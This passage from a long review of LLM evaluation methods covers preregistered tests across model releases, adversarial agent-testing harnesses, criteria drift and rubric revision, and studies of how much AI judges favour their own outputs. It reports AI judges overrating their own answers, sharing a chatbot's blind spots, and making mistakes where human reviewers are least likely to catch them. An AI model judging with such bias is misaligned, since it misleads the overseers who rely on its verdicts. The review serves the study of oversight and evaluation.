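Repeated attempts can produce a false finding even when each one is respectable. Suppose there is no real effect and a researcher tries 11 configurations, meaning combinations of prompt and settings. If each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{11} = 1 - 0.569 \approx 0.43$$

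With 45 independent configurations, the chance that at least one errs reaches 90 percent. Configurations that share a model and a dataset won't be fully independent, and if they all erred together, the chance would stay at 5 percent. A researcher who commits to a single configuration before seeing any results also faces a 5 percent chance, however many others were possible.

Thomas and colleagues wanted to restore that protection for models anyone can query at any time. In their protocol, a researcher develops a procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. The researcher can't tune prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when the procedure is registered.

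They tested the protocol by playing a researcher who wants a false result. In one task, the researcher hopes to show that many peer reviews are AI-written, using 100 reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, the researcher hopes to show that a diet programme works, using 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, kept by people who were in no programme. The model says which day had fewer calories, and the correct answer is the second day in about half the pairs. The 11 configurations included a plain prompt, one with worked examples and a slanted one that presented polished wording as possible evidence of AI authorship. GPT-5.1 Chat labelled 8 reviews as AI-written with the slanted prompt and 2 with the plain one. Grok 4.1 Fast, the next model to give usable answers, labelled only 2 with the slanted prompt.

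The table gives the totals for 20 models from four companies. The counts of usable combinations come from adding up the study's published results.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0% AI-written | Second day lower in about 50% |
| Counted as a false finding | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Usable combinations of model and configuration | 197 | 184 |
| Combinations that gave a false finding | 23 | 44 |
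| False findings that recurred on the next model | 6 | 12 |
| False findings blocked | 73.9% | 72.7% |

The 53 percent threshold is lenient. A judge tossing a coin for each of 100 diary pairs would reach it about 31 percent of the time. As Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, a conventional test at the 5 percent level would require 59 percent, and only two of the 44 false findings reached that. Most of the "hacks" in the diary task were therefore probably small fluctuations rather than successful manipulations.

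The protocol was still effective, because p-hacking often means picking out a lucky fluctuation. A researcher who could search all the configurations would have found a false result on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable diary answers. But a configuration that had worked on one model worked on the next only 27 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for all usable combinations, so choosing one that had already worked barely improved the odds. In the review task the corresponding figures were 26 and 12 percent, which suggests that some prompts did produce false results on successive models.

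Thomas and colleagues then followed their own protocol, registering the 11 configurations, the thresholds and the rules for eligible models on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out on 31 March. Seven configurations had given false findings on the previous model, GPT-5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 had come out shortly before the registration and wasn't on the registered list of pilot models. Counting from GPT-5.3 Chat instead gives five failures out of five, so including GPT-5.4 didn't make the result look stronger. However, seven cases are too few to establish a rate.

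The protocol gave less protection when the imaginary researcher cheated more cleverly, by registering the configuration with the strongest or most frequent past success. It still blocked at least 60 percent of false findings. When all the models came from a single company, it blocked at least half, though the samples were small. Real effects survived about as well as when the same model repeated the measurement, and the median wait for a new model was about ten days. The hospital could use the new model as the judge, but not as the chatbot if it wants to learn about the one its patients already use.

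### Experts before the run, models during it

A related proposal involves human experts at the start of an evaluation to save their time. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes open-source software for testing AI agents under pressure from a hostile user. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which shares the software's name. Experts first describe the agent's field, set the goals, check which measures matter most and configure the scoring rules. Bousetouane calls this role "Human-on-the-Bridge" and contrasts it with having people approve each decision or monitor the system as it runs.

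AI agents do most of the remaining work. One plans the conversation and selects traps from a library, such as a fabricated policy or a false claim of authority. Another plays the user and adapts its messages to the replies. Three jurors, by default one strict, one lenient and one contrarian, read the whole transcript and score it from 0 to 10 on each measure. The software takes the median and computes a confidence value from the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the jurors gave a medical agent 8, 7 and 3 for safety, the median would be 7 and the confidence 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. Under some settings, if the gap is wide, the jurors read one another's reasons and score again.

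Bousetouane brings the experts in early mainly because they can't read every transcript. Involving them early means the criteria come from people, but it doesn't by itself prevent anyone from changing them. The design lets teams reuse and adapt the setup, so a team disappointed by one run could alter the scoring rules before the next. A hash and an amendment rule would make such a change visible. The experts also leave much of the test to models, since the planner chooses which traps the agent faces and the jurors decide what counts as falling into one.

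### Wrong thresholds and careless judges

Fixing criteria early ensures only that nobody has tuned them to the result. The criteria can still be wrong, as Zhu and Zhang found when they tried to measure how well a model could tell, from a partly finished solution to an arithmetic problem, whether the final answer would be correct. Each problem came with four candidate solutions. The plan required the model to rank them in nearly the same order when asked twice, with a typical rank correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 means identical order, but the result was 0.40.

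The model's individual probability estimates typically moved by less than 0.01 between attempts. But in about 84 percent of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank, and tiny changes reversed the order. More measurement wouldn't have helped, because in a simulation even a design with 748,000 calls to the model met the threshold in none of 500 runs. Zhu and Zhang had fixed the threshold without first measuring whether it was attainable. They estimate that a pilot with about 2 percent of the study's calls would have exposed the problem. They now recommend running a pilot before freezing a threshold, although that means looking at some outputs first, which is also how criteria drift begins.

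Fixing the criteria in advance also doesn't ensure that the judge applies them correctly. In Decay World, Zhang banned more than twenty words, including "energy" and "friction", from the models' first answers. This criterion was so explicit that a simple program could have checked it by searching for the listed words. Yet the GPT judge sometimes reported banned words that weren't in the answer, and more often objected to words that were there but not on the list. A human audited the 18 cases on which the two judges disagreed and found one of these errors in 16 of the GPT judge's verdicts.

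The better judge in one world wasn't reliably better in another. On the disputed cases in Aristotle's world, the GPT judge matched the human audit 14 times out of 17 and the Claude judge 3 times. In the world where force produces velocity, Claude matched it 10 times out of 12 and GPT twice. Using either judge alone would have given many wrong verdicts in at least one world, even though both had fixed criteria throughout.

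Zhang had committed in advance to a human audit whenever the judges disagreed on more than 25 percent of the outputs, and all three worlds triggered it. But the audit covered only the disputed cases, so it would miss any answer that both judges wrongly passed.

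## The view that criteria must be revised once outputs are seen

The person who audited Zhang's disputed cases checked answers against a fixed list of banned words. Most criteria are less explicit, and people who check outputs against them often change their minds about the criteria. The case against writing everything in advance rests on this observation. An evaluator can write criteria only for the failures she can imagine, and language models fail in ways nobody imagined. A list she locks before reading any output will therefore leave out some failures that matter, so a dangerous answer can get full marks even if she locked the list honestly.

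### People who found their criteria by grading

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), for which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automated checks for a language model's output. They watched nine developers use it, all of whom had experience building software on language models and had answered a post on Twitter.

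The task was entity extraction, which means picking out the people, companies and other named things in a text. GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. It was instructed not to extract hashtags as entities. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks. EvalGen suggested criteria, which they could edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then wrote several candidate checks for each criterion, some as Python code and some as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the participant marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the candidates that best matched those marks.

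The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had.

Two participants, for example, at first failed any output in which even one extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. If the model extracted "Nike", "Serena Williams" and "breakfast" from a tweet, the output would fail the original criterion but pass the revised one.

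Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied "#Nike" and sometimes wrote plain "Nike", and wasn't sure whether the plain version was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Two others interpreted the hashtag rule differently. One wanted Nike left out if the tweet mentioned it only in a hashtag, while the other wanted it extracted without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same program, which searched for the "#" character and so matched only the second person's grades.

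The hashtag and proper-noun cases support different conclusions. The instruction about hashtags was ambiguous, and people discovered this by reading outputs. The proper-noun case looks more like what preregistration is meant to prevent, since the model kept missing a standard and people lowered it. They may have been right to lower it if an occasional common noun like "breakfast" was acceptable in the product, but the study didn't test whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones. Grading can also make people settle on a standard too soon. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

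Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. They doubt that more time would have produced final criteria, since the participants had adapted theirs to one model's behaviour and a new model could require further changes. They compare this with courts, which keep refining their standards as cases arrive. But a study of nine people working briefly on much the same task can't prove that fixing criteria in advance is impossible, and Shankar and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and limited time. The participants also looked through the table of outputs before they wrote any criteria, so the study doesn't show what they would have written without seeing it. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes on tweets, though the remaining mistakes wouldn't necessarily be easier to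 foresee.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in other kinds of work. Its 12 participants, who had experience of using AI judges in business, worked on tasks such as triaging patients and screening CVs. They discovered criteria gradually as they read the scores, and one wondered "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Three members of the EvalGen team also worked on this study, so it isn't an independent replication.

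### Learning from the outputs or overfitting to them

A study of how outputs change people's criteria has to collect some criteria before anyone sees an output. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) did this in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, which first appeared in October 2024. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had used such services. Each person worked on three scenarios from one field, such as advising someone with Crohn's disease or giving a hint on a half-solved equation. Five language models did the same work for both fields. For each scenario, the human participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then about fifteen minutes reading three chatbots' answers and adding or revising criteria.

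The dietitians' criteria moved towards presentation, as these averages show.

| Theme of the criteria | Written before seeing answers | Added or revised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable output | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Medical professionals | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Personalisation | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The right-hand column counts only additions and revisions, so the low figure for follow-up questions doesn't mean the dietitians dropped their earlier criteria on that theme.

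Some of the new criteria were clearly useful. After an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both. Her criteria also excluded ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so the answer probably showed her another case of a standard she already held. Experts, lay people and models also added criteria that merely described features the answers already had. One dietitian, for instance, wanted a bulleted list of foods beneath the recommendations.

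Szymanski and colleagues leave open whether this is real drift or overfitting, the machine-learning term for fitting a set of examples so closely that the result works badly on new ones. Part of the explanation may be that people who see the same evidence tend to shift their views in the same direction, which would make their criteria converge even if the evidence were poor.

The language models relied most on the answers. They wrote criteria about what the answers contained and, unlike the people, added none about what was missing or wrong. One model's criteria required answers to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. When a model revises a rubric this way, a mistake in the answers can become a requirement. These were models from 2024 with deliberately minimal instructions,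 so current ones may do better.

An evaluator can separate learning from overfitting by trying the revised criteria on outputs that the reviser hasn't seen, preferably from a different generator. A criterion against harmful diets would still catch bad advice there, but one requiring bulleted lists would fail a good answer that named the foods in a sentence. Szymanski and colleagues didn't run such a test, but *SkillCoach* (2026) reports a similar one for rubrics that grade how AI agents carry out tasks. It compares original and revised rubrics on 50 test cases from ten held-out families of tasks, for which human annotators had prepared a reference list of key points. The original rubrics scored 71.56 for covering those points, and the revised ones scored 83.70. This is evidence of learning, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did the scoring, and a rubric that covers more points doesn't necessarily produce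 more accurate grades.

Supporters of setting criteria before seeing outputs and supporters of revising them afterward both cite teachers as an example. Shankar and colleagues point out that instructors often update a rubric as they meet common errors. Szymanski and colleagues cite the standard advice to write the rubric before reading any student's work. A teacher can do both if she regrades the earlier essays after each change, which is manageable for thirty essays but becomes much more work when there are thousands.

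### Repairing rubrics against attempted solutions

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) hands the whole process of revision to language models. The paper gives the example of a user who wants a "Total" column in a sales spreadsheet and no changes to the other sheets. The rubric requires the column to exist, the totals to be right and the other sheets to stay unmodified. One attempt calculates the totals with formulas. Another pastes in the same numbers, which won't update if someone corrects a sales figure. Both earn full marks under the rubric, and the rubric's omission becomes obvious only when someone compares the two. A third attempt uses formulas but restyles a heading on another sheet, and the rubric leaves unclear whether that counts as a modification.

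In RubricCraft, solver models attempt the task, and a grader applies every criterion to every attempt and cites its evidence. An analyser then looks for four defects: criteria that fail good work, important differences that no criterion covers, criteria that give every attempt the same verdict, and criteria that the grader can't decide from the evidence. The third is only a warning sign, since all the attempts may have met a necessary safety requirement. A fixer edits the faulty lines, and the cycle repeats until the rubric passes or reaches the round limit. RubricCraft then freezes the accepted rubric and records its hash.

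Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the result on 259 spreadsheet tasks. They called an output wrong if fewer than 80 percent of the cells it had to fill or change matched a reference workbook. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5 percent of the 312 wrong outputs. Rubrics that the same model wrote without this process, from the task and the starting workbook, passed 42.6 percent.

Most of that improvement was already present in RubricCraft's first drafts, so the result supports revision less strongly than it appears to. The drafting model had a detailed checklist prompt and could see how the reference solution differed from the starting workbook. A further test separates the effect of drafting from that of revision by having the judge grade GPT-6 Astra's outputs three times under each kind of rubric.

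| Rubric | Share of 105 wrong outputs passed |
|---|---|
| Simple rubric | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft's first draft | 32.7% |
| Draft revised against one model's attempts | 32.1% |
| Draft revised against three models' attempts | 40.6% |

Revising the criteria against one model's attempts made almost no difference. Using three models' attempts let more wrong outputs through, partly because the reference workbooks contained errors. In an audit of 19 such revisions, AI reviewers found a faulty reference in 11 cases, so some of the "wrong" outputs may have been right. The reviewers judged 11 of the revisions helpful, 4 harmful and 4 neutral.

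The harmful revisions included accepting a mistake that all three solvers had made. This is overfitting, and correlated errors make it more likely. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe the three solvers as coming from three families, but OpenAI made two of them. They also used the revised rubrics to grade the same outputs that had prompted the revisions, so they don't claim an improvement on unseen work.

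Choosing between an old and a new rubric can also bring back the original circularity. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes a method of comparing rubrics by testing them on synthetic pairs of answers, and acknowledges that the model making the comparison may misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code. If that model shares the generator's blind spot, it could easily prefer the rubric with the same blind spot.

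### The argument for giving judges discretion

Some arguments for revision don't depend on experiments. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any finite fixed list of criteria, some possible true measure of quality has no correlation with the list. They take this as a limit on static rubrics. But a revised list is finite too, and the proof doesn't show that anyone cares about the measure the list misses.

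A more philosophical argument concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the aims and values that people intend. Automating the evaluation of alignment requires specifying what counts as misalignment and testing whether a system's behaviour fits that specification. An AI judge can do the testing, because people can check its verdicts against the specification, but they have no independent standard to check the specification itself against. Suppose a system's principles require honesty and kindness, and a frightened patient asks about her chances. Until someone decides which principle matters more here, there is no reference verdict for checking the judge's answer.

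General principles often leave cases like this open, so on this view a judge needs discretion, meaning latitude in applying imperfect principles. The judge must also be able to handle cases that the rules don't settle, and to do so predictably, and people must be able to identify and correct its mistakes. A judge that met these conditions would deserve trust even if nobody could verify all its reasoning, much as scientists trust results that they have no time to replicate.

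The premise about principles is sound. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) also holds that principles inevitably conflict or fail to decide some cases. Even the doctor's line about same-day assessment leaves open whether a phone call with a nurse is enough.

Discretion gives the judge back the choice that fixed criteria were meant to remove. A judge with enough latitude could decide that a daughter watching her father at home counts as assessment, and pass the chatbot's advice. If that reading comes from habits the judge shares with the chatbot, the grading is as circular as before. Predictability doesn't prevent this, because a judge that always favours its own model family is predictable. Correction would help, but people can correct a mistake only if they have a standard for recognising it, and the argument starts from the premise that the specification has no independent standard.

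People often recognise a bad verdict before they can state the rule it breaks, as EvalGen's users did, and a defender could cite this in reply. But in that case the people supply the standard, and the judge only proposes interpretations for them to accept or reject.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* examines datasets used for safety training and finds that models trained on them develop their own ways of interpreting and applying the principles, rather than simply copying the discretion of the people who teach them. People may struggle to notice when this goes wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that optimisation would concentrate AI agents' mistakes among those that human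 reviewers are least likely to catch. People are therefore least able to check how a judge uses discretion on the tasks where the case for discretion is strongest.

A judge with narrower discretion could avoid much of this difficulty by flagging cases that the rubric doesn't settle, such as the phone call with the nurse, and leaving the decision to the doctor. Her ruling would go into the next version of the rubric. The judge may still miss some unclear cases, so the doctor would need to read some unflagged ones too.

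### Revising on a pilot, then freezing

Evaluators can keep much of the benefit of both approaches by revising the criteria on one set of outputs and scoring another. In the hospital's case, the doctor would first draft a rubric from the patients' questions alone, as Szymanski and colleagues recommend for experts, to record her own standards. She would next read pilot answers from several chatbots, including some known to be bad, and revise the rubric, noting a reason for each change. A second pilot batch would help her find criteria that only describe the first batch. Then she would date and lock the rubric and use it to score answers she hasn't seen.

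Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure for *EverydayBench*, a benchmark of 77 everyday tasks such as choosing a product or planning a trip. At least three people prepared each task. They revised the criteria using good and bad pilot results until the rubric accepted valid alternatives and penalised known failures, then kept the criteria fixed while scoring 23 agent configurations. The criteria don't prescribe an answer. In a task about renting a studio, for example, any property can pass if its costs are within the limits and its own listing supports the agent's claims.

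The pilot and scored runs of EverydayBench used the same tasks, which makes sense when every task has its own rubric. A hospital that applies one rubric to many questions should use different questions for its pilot, because otherwise it won't learn whether the rubric works on new ones.

The pilot also has to be large enough to reveal the failures that matter. If a failure occurs in a share *q* of answers, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* independently drawn answers is

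$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

One of EvalGen's users thought everyone should look at 20 or more examples before choosing criteria. Twenty examples have an 88 percent chance of including a failure that affects 10 percent of answers, but only a 33 percent chance of including one that affects 2 percent. The doctor would need 149 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the 2 percent failure. For a failure that affects one answer in a thousand, she would need almost 3,000, and in every case she would also have to recognise the failure when she saw it.

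Dated versions matter because a change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the chatbot, as in Huyen's example of the coherence score. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates such a silent change by keeping the judge model and the 0-to-4 scale the same but telling the judge to choose the lower score whenever two seem plausible.

People's grading standards also change. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, with some control ideas repeated in both. The researchers subtracted each person's change on the control ideas from their later ratings of AI-generated ideas. If someone rated the controls 0.5 points higher in the second wave and the AI's ideas 0.8 points higher, only 0.3 points would count as improvement. The hospital could similarly regrade a fixed set of old answers under each new version of the rubric.

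Chen and colleagues suggest keeping broad criteria such as factuality and safety constant while the detailed items beneath them change. This would make it easier to see which part of a score is comparable over time. But keeping a criterion called "safety" does little to make scores comparable if the items that define it change every month.

Even when the criteria stay fixed, the facts they refer to can change. Huang and colleagues judged one set of saved outputs twice, 30 days apart. The average score fell from 68.98 to 61.42 percent because prices and other details had changed on the web pages that the agents cited. An evaluator therefore needs to record the date of the judging as well as the version of the rubric.

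The procedure can't deal with a kind of failure that first appears in the scored set. Suppose a chatbot warns against ibuprofen, suggests paracetamol, and tells the father in plain language to see a doctor today, but adds that he should drive himself there. That is dangerous for a man who may be bleeding inside his skull, yet the answer meets all four of the doctor's criteria and scores 1.00. If she adds a criterion about driving and recalculates, she has fitted the criteria to results she has seen. If she does nothing, the score doesn't reflect a danger she knows about.

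She can report the original score, describe the failure next to it, and add the new line to a version for fresh answers. Meanwhile, the hospital can keep the chatbot away from patients, since it doesn't have to decide on the score alone. A general line such as "contains no other dangerous advice" might have caught the problem without an amendment, but it would have left the judge to decide what counts as dangerous. A judge with the same gaps in knowledge as the chatbot might have passed the answer anyway.

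## How much AI judges favour their own outputs

A single wrong verdict can't show whether a judge favoured its own output or lacked the ability to judge correctly, so researchers compare large numbers of verdicts. Most recent studies find that early measurements exaggerated the favouritism, but they differ widely on how much there is.

### Early evidence

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models that were better at recognising their own summaries of news articles also preferred them more strongly. This correlation suggests that judges recognise their own work and reward it, but doesn't establish that recognition causes the preference. A more capable model might recognise its summaries more easily and also write better ones. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) discuss the correlation in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*.

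In the same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that judges favour text they find familiar. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model would have given each successive word a high probability. According to the summary in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 showed significant self-preference, and AI judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than human evaluators did. On this account, a judge favours its own answers because they are usually the most predictable to it, and it would also favour an unrelated model's answer that was equally predictable.

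### A strong model may be right about itself

Suppose a strong model and a weaker one each answer the same 100 medical questions, and a panel of doctors finds the strong model's answer better on 80 of them. If the strong model judges all 100 pairs and picks its own answer 80 times, it may have made no mistakes. If the weaker model judges the same pairs and picks its own answer 40 times, at least 20 of those choices are wrong, because the doctors found its answer better on only 20 questions. Counting how often each model picks its own answer makes the strong model look twice as biased, although only the weaker one overrates itself.

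Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with checkable answers, so they did not need doctors. They gave 11 judges mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from a knowledge test called MMLU, and programming tasks. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. To test whether a preference was justified, they looked only at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

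The judges' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. In mathematics, when the largest Qwen judge chose its own answer, that answer was correct about 97 percent of the time, and the figure for a large Llama judge was 95 percent. On the other two kinds of task, the figures for both judges were between 81 and 89 percent. But when the Qwen judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 73 percent of the time on MMLU.

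These results are compatible because a strong judge is rarely wrong. Suppose it has the right answer in 96 of 100 such pairs, and votes for its own answer in 94 of those and in 3 of the 4 where it is wrong. Then 94 of its 97 votes for its own answer, or 97 percent, are correct, even though it chose its own answer in three of the four pairs where that answer was wrong. Someone comparing average scores might reasonably ignore those three votes, but someone using the judge to catch a chatbot's mistakes can't, because those are the cases the judge is meant to catch.

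### Comparing a judge with a panel

Most requests have no answer key. For these, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge's preferences with those of a panel of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers measured how often the judge preferred its own answers to a rival's, then subtracted how often the panel preferred those same answers. They sampled 500 examples from each of three datasets, covering general requests, translation from German and truthfulness.

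In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers 52.3 percent of the time, while the panel preferred them 54.5 percent of the time, so the model slightly underrated itself. Small models had much larger gaps. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for a version with 14 billion parameters. With 500 questions, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of 2.1 points could be chance.

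The panel might have its own biases, so Chen, Wang and colleagues compared it with human annotators on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel preferred the larger model's answer in 66 percent of cases and the humans in 63 percent, but they agreed on only 74 percent of pairs. The totals were close because the disagreements largely cancelled out. The panel is therefore better for estimating an average gap than for showing which verdicts were wrong.

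### Pairs of equally good answers

A fair judge has no reason to keep choosing its own answer over an equally good one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

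Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from the others. A judge's vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer in both orders of presentation. Some judges are more decisive than others, so Yang and colleagues also measured how often a judge chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. They measured self-preference as the difference between the two rates.

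| Judge | Firmly chose its own answer | Baseline with others' answers | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. On average, the models favoured their own answers by less than 2 percentage points, but hardly any of the judges were close to that average. An evaluator who relied on it could easily pick a judge with a large bias in one direction or the other, such as LongCat or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

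Thirteen of the models could reliably spot the better answer when the quality gap was large, but most were still biased. Six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, and three were in between. Yang and colleagues also had four of the models that most favoured their own answers compare answers on one property at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, and take a majority vote. This cut the bias by 31.5 percent on average. The reduction was by far the largest in LongCat, at about 70 percent.

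The test has two weaknesses. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 about half the time. This was often more than the margin for calling two answers equal, so some pairs counted as equal probably weren't. In a check on hard cases, human experts' groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8 percent of pairs. This is respectable, but the errors could still favour particular models.

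The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues claim. By their definition, it counts each pair of outside answers in both directions, so one firm choice counts as one success and one failure. The baseline therefore measures how decisive the judge is and can never exceed 50 percent. It can't correct for a general preference that the judge's own answers satisfy. A judge that likes and writes bulleted lists would seem to favour its own answers even if it liked everyone's bulleted lists equally.

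### The case that little favouritism remains

A judge can also overrate itself through incompetence alone. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which its own answer is truly better. Let *l* be the rate at which it picks its own answer when that answer is better, and *h* the rate when it is worse. The gap between the wins it awards itself and the wins it deserves is

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,h - a\,(1-l)$$

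Suppose a weak model deserves to win 10 percent of comparisons and can't tell good answers from bad, so it effectively judges by coin toss. Then *h* and *l* are both 0.5, and the gap is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The model overrates itself by 40 percentage points even though it has no preference for its own answers. A strong model that deserved to win 90 percent of comparisons and judged the same way would underrate itself by 40 points.

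Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this problem. They begin with a question on which the judge's own answer is wrong, or clearly worse, and a reference model's answer is better. They record the probability that the judge votes for its own bad answer. Then they replace it with a bad answer to the same question from a third model and record the probability again:

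$$\Delta = P(\text{votes for its own bad answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's bad answer})$$

If the judge is only confused by the question, it should make the same mistake whoever wrote the bad answer, so the difference should be about zero. Any difference above zero counts as self-preference here. For the half-billion-parameter Qwen model on general requests, the first probability was 49.8 percent and the difference was −0.2 points. Its huge gap in the panel study therefore almost certainly came from choosing at random.

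Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 54 combinations of judge and dataset. Only 28 of these still showed a statistically significant surplus. Both counts come from adding up their published results.

| Task | Judges with a significant surplus | Size of those surpluses, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 of 11 | 12.4 to 20.0 |
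| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 7 of 11 | 2.8 to 23.3 |
| Programming | 7 of 11 | 1.0 to 10.3 |
| General requests | 5 of 8 | 4.9 to 22.9 |
| Translation | 3 of 3 | 3.1 to 8.1 |
| Truthfulness | 3 of 3 | 9.1 to 12.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 1 of 3 | 6.5 |
| News summaries | 0 of 4 | none |

The early evidence of self-preference, which came from news summaries, held up worst. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave other models' inferior summaries a higher chance of a vote than their own inferior summaries, by roughly 18 to 23 percentage points. Taken alone, the 47 to 50 percent chance they gave their own would look like strong self-preference. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so the result depends on its judgments.

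Uncertainty looks like a better explanation for many of the remaining errors too. Roytburg and colleagues gauged how unsure a judge was by how evenly it split its probability between two answers. On questions the judge had got wrong, it was about as unsure when assessing its own answer as when assessing someone else's. They conclude that poor judging explains 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference on average, leaving 10.4 percent that exceeds the control.

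On this reading, researchers have mostly been observing judges that can't grade answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Calling this narcissism would then lead developers to the wrong remedy, because training a judge to favour its own outputs less may only train it on noise.

The argument is strong and should change how people measure self-preference. But the 10 percent figure makes the remaining self-preference sound smaller than it is, because it averages percentage reductions across tests. A judge that disfavours itself counts as a reduction of more than 100 percent, which offsets judges that still favour themselves. In the 28 tests with a significant surplus, the average reduction was about 75 percent and the average surplus was about 10 percentage points. Selecting only the significant tests probably overstates the typical surplus somewhat, but those are still the judges evaluators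 should worry about.

The judges with the largest surpluses were often more capable. On general requests, the Qwen models' surplus rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. This contradicts the earlier impression that larger judges are less partial. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's own wrong answers had a 54.1 percent chance of getting its vote, compared with 34.1 percent for other models' wrong answers. The difference is large but rests on only 20 questions, because the model seldom got one wrong.

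The control may also remove some bias along with the confusion. If the substitute answer comes from a model closely related to the judge, any bias towards related models raises both probabilities and cancels out in the difference between them.

A judge's ignorance can be as harmful as favouritism. A judge that shares the chatbot's ignorance about warfarin and head injuries would pass the dangerous advice, yet its surplus would be zero because it treats all authors alike.

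### Wording, labels and reasoning

The surplus could come from the answer's style, its apparent author, or its reasoning. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. They dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the panel for this test. When the rewriting made the answers more attractive, Llama-3.1-8B's gap fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. When it made them humorous, Qwen2.5-7B's gap fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points and Qwen2.5-72B's from 2.0 to 1.2.

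Wording therefore seems to account for a substantial part of the gap, but some of it remained after every rewrite. The rest could come from the content or from traces of the original wording. To check that rewriting preserved meaning, the researchers plotted numerical representations of the texts before and after, and found that the two sets overlapped. Such a plot could easily fail to show a changed dose or a dropped warning.

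Shared training data also reduced the gap. After Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same set of conversations, the Llama model's gap fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and the Qwen model's from 2.1 to 1.1. The two models may have started to write more alike, to judge more alike, or both, and this result doesn't show which.

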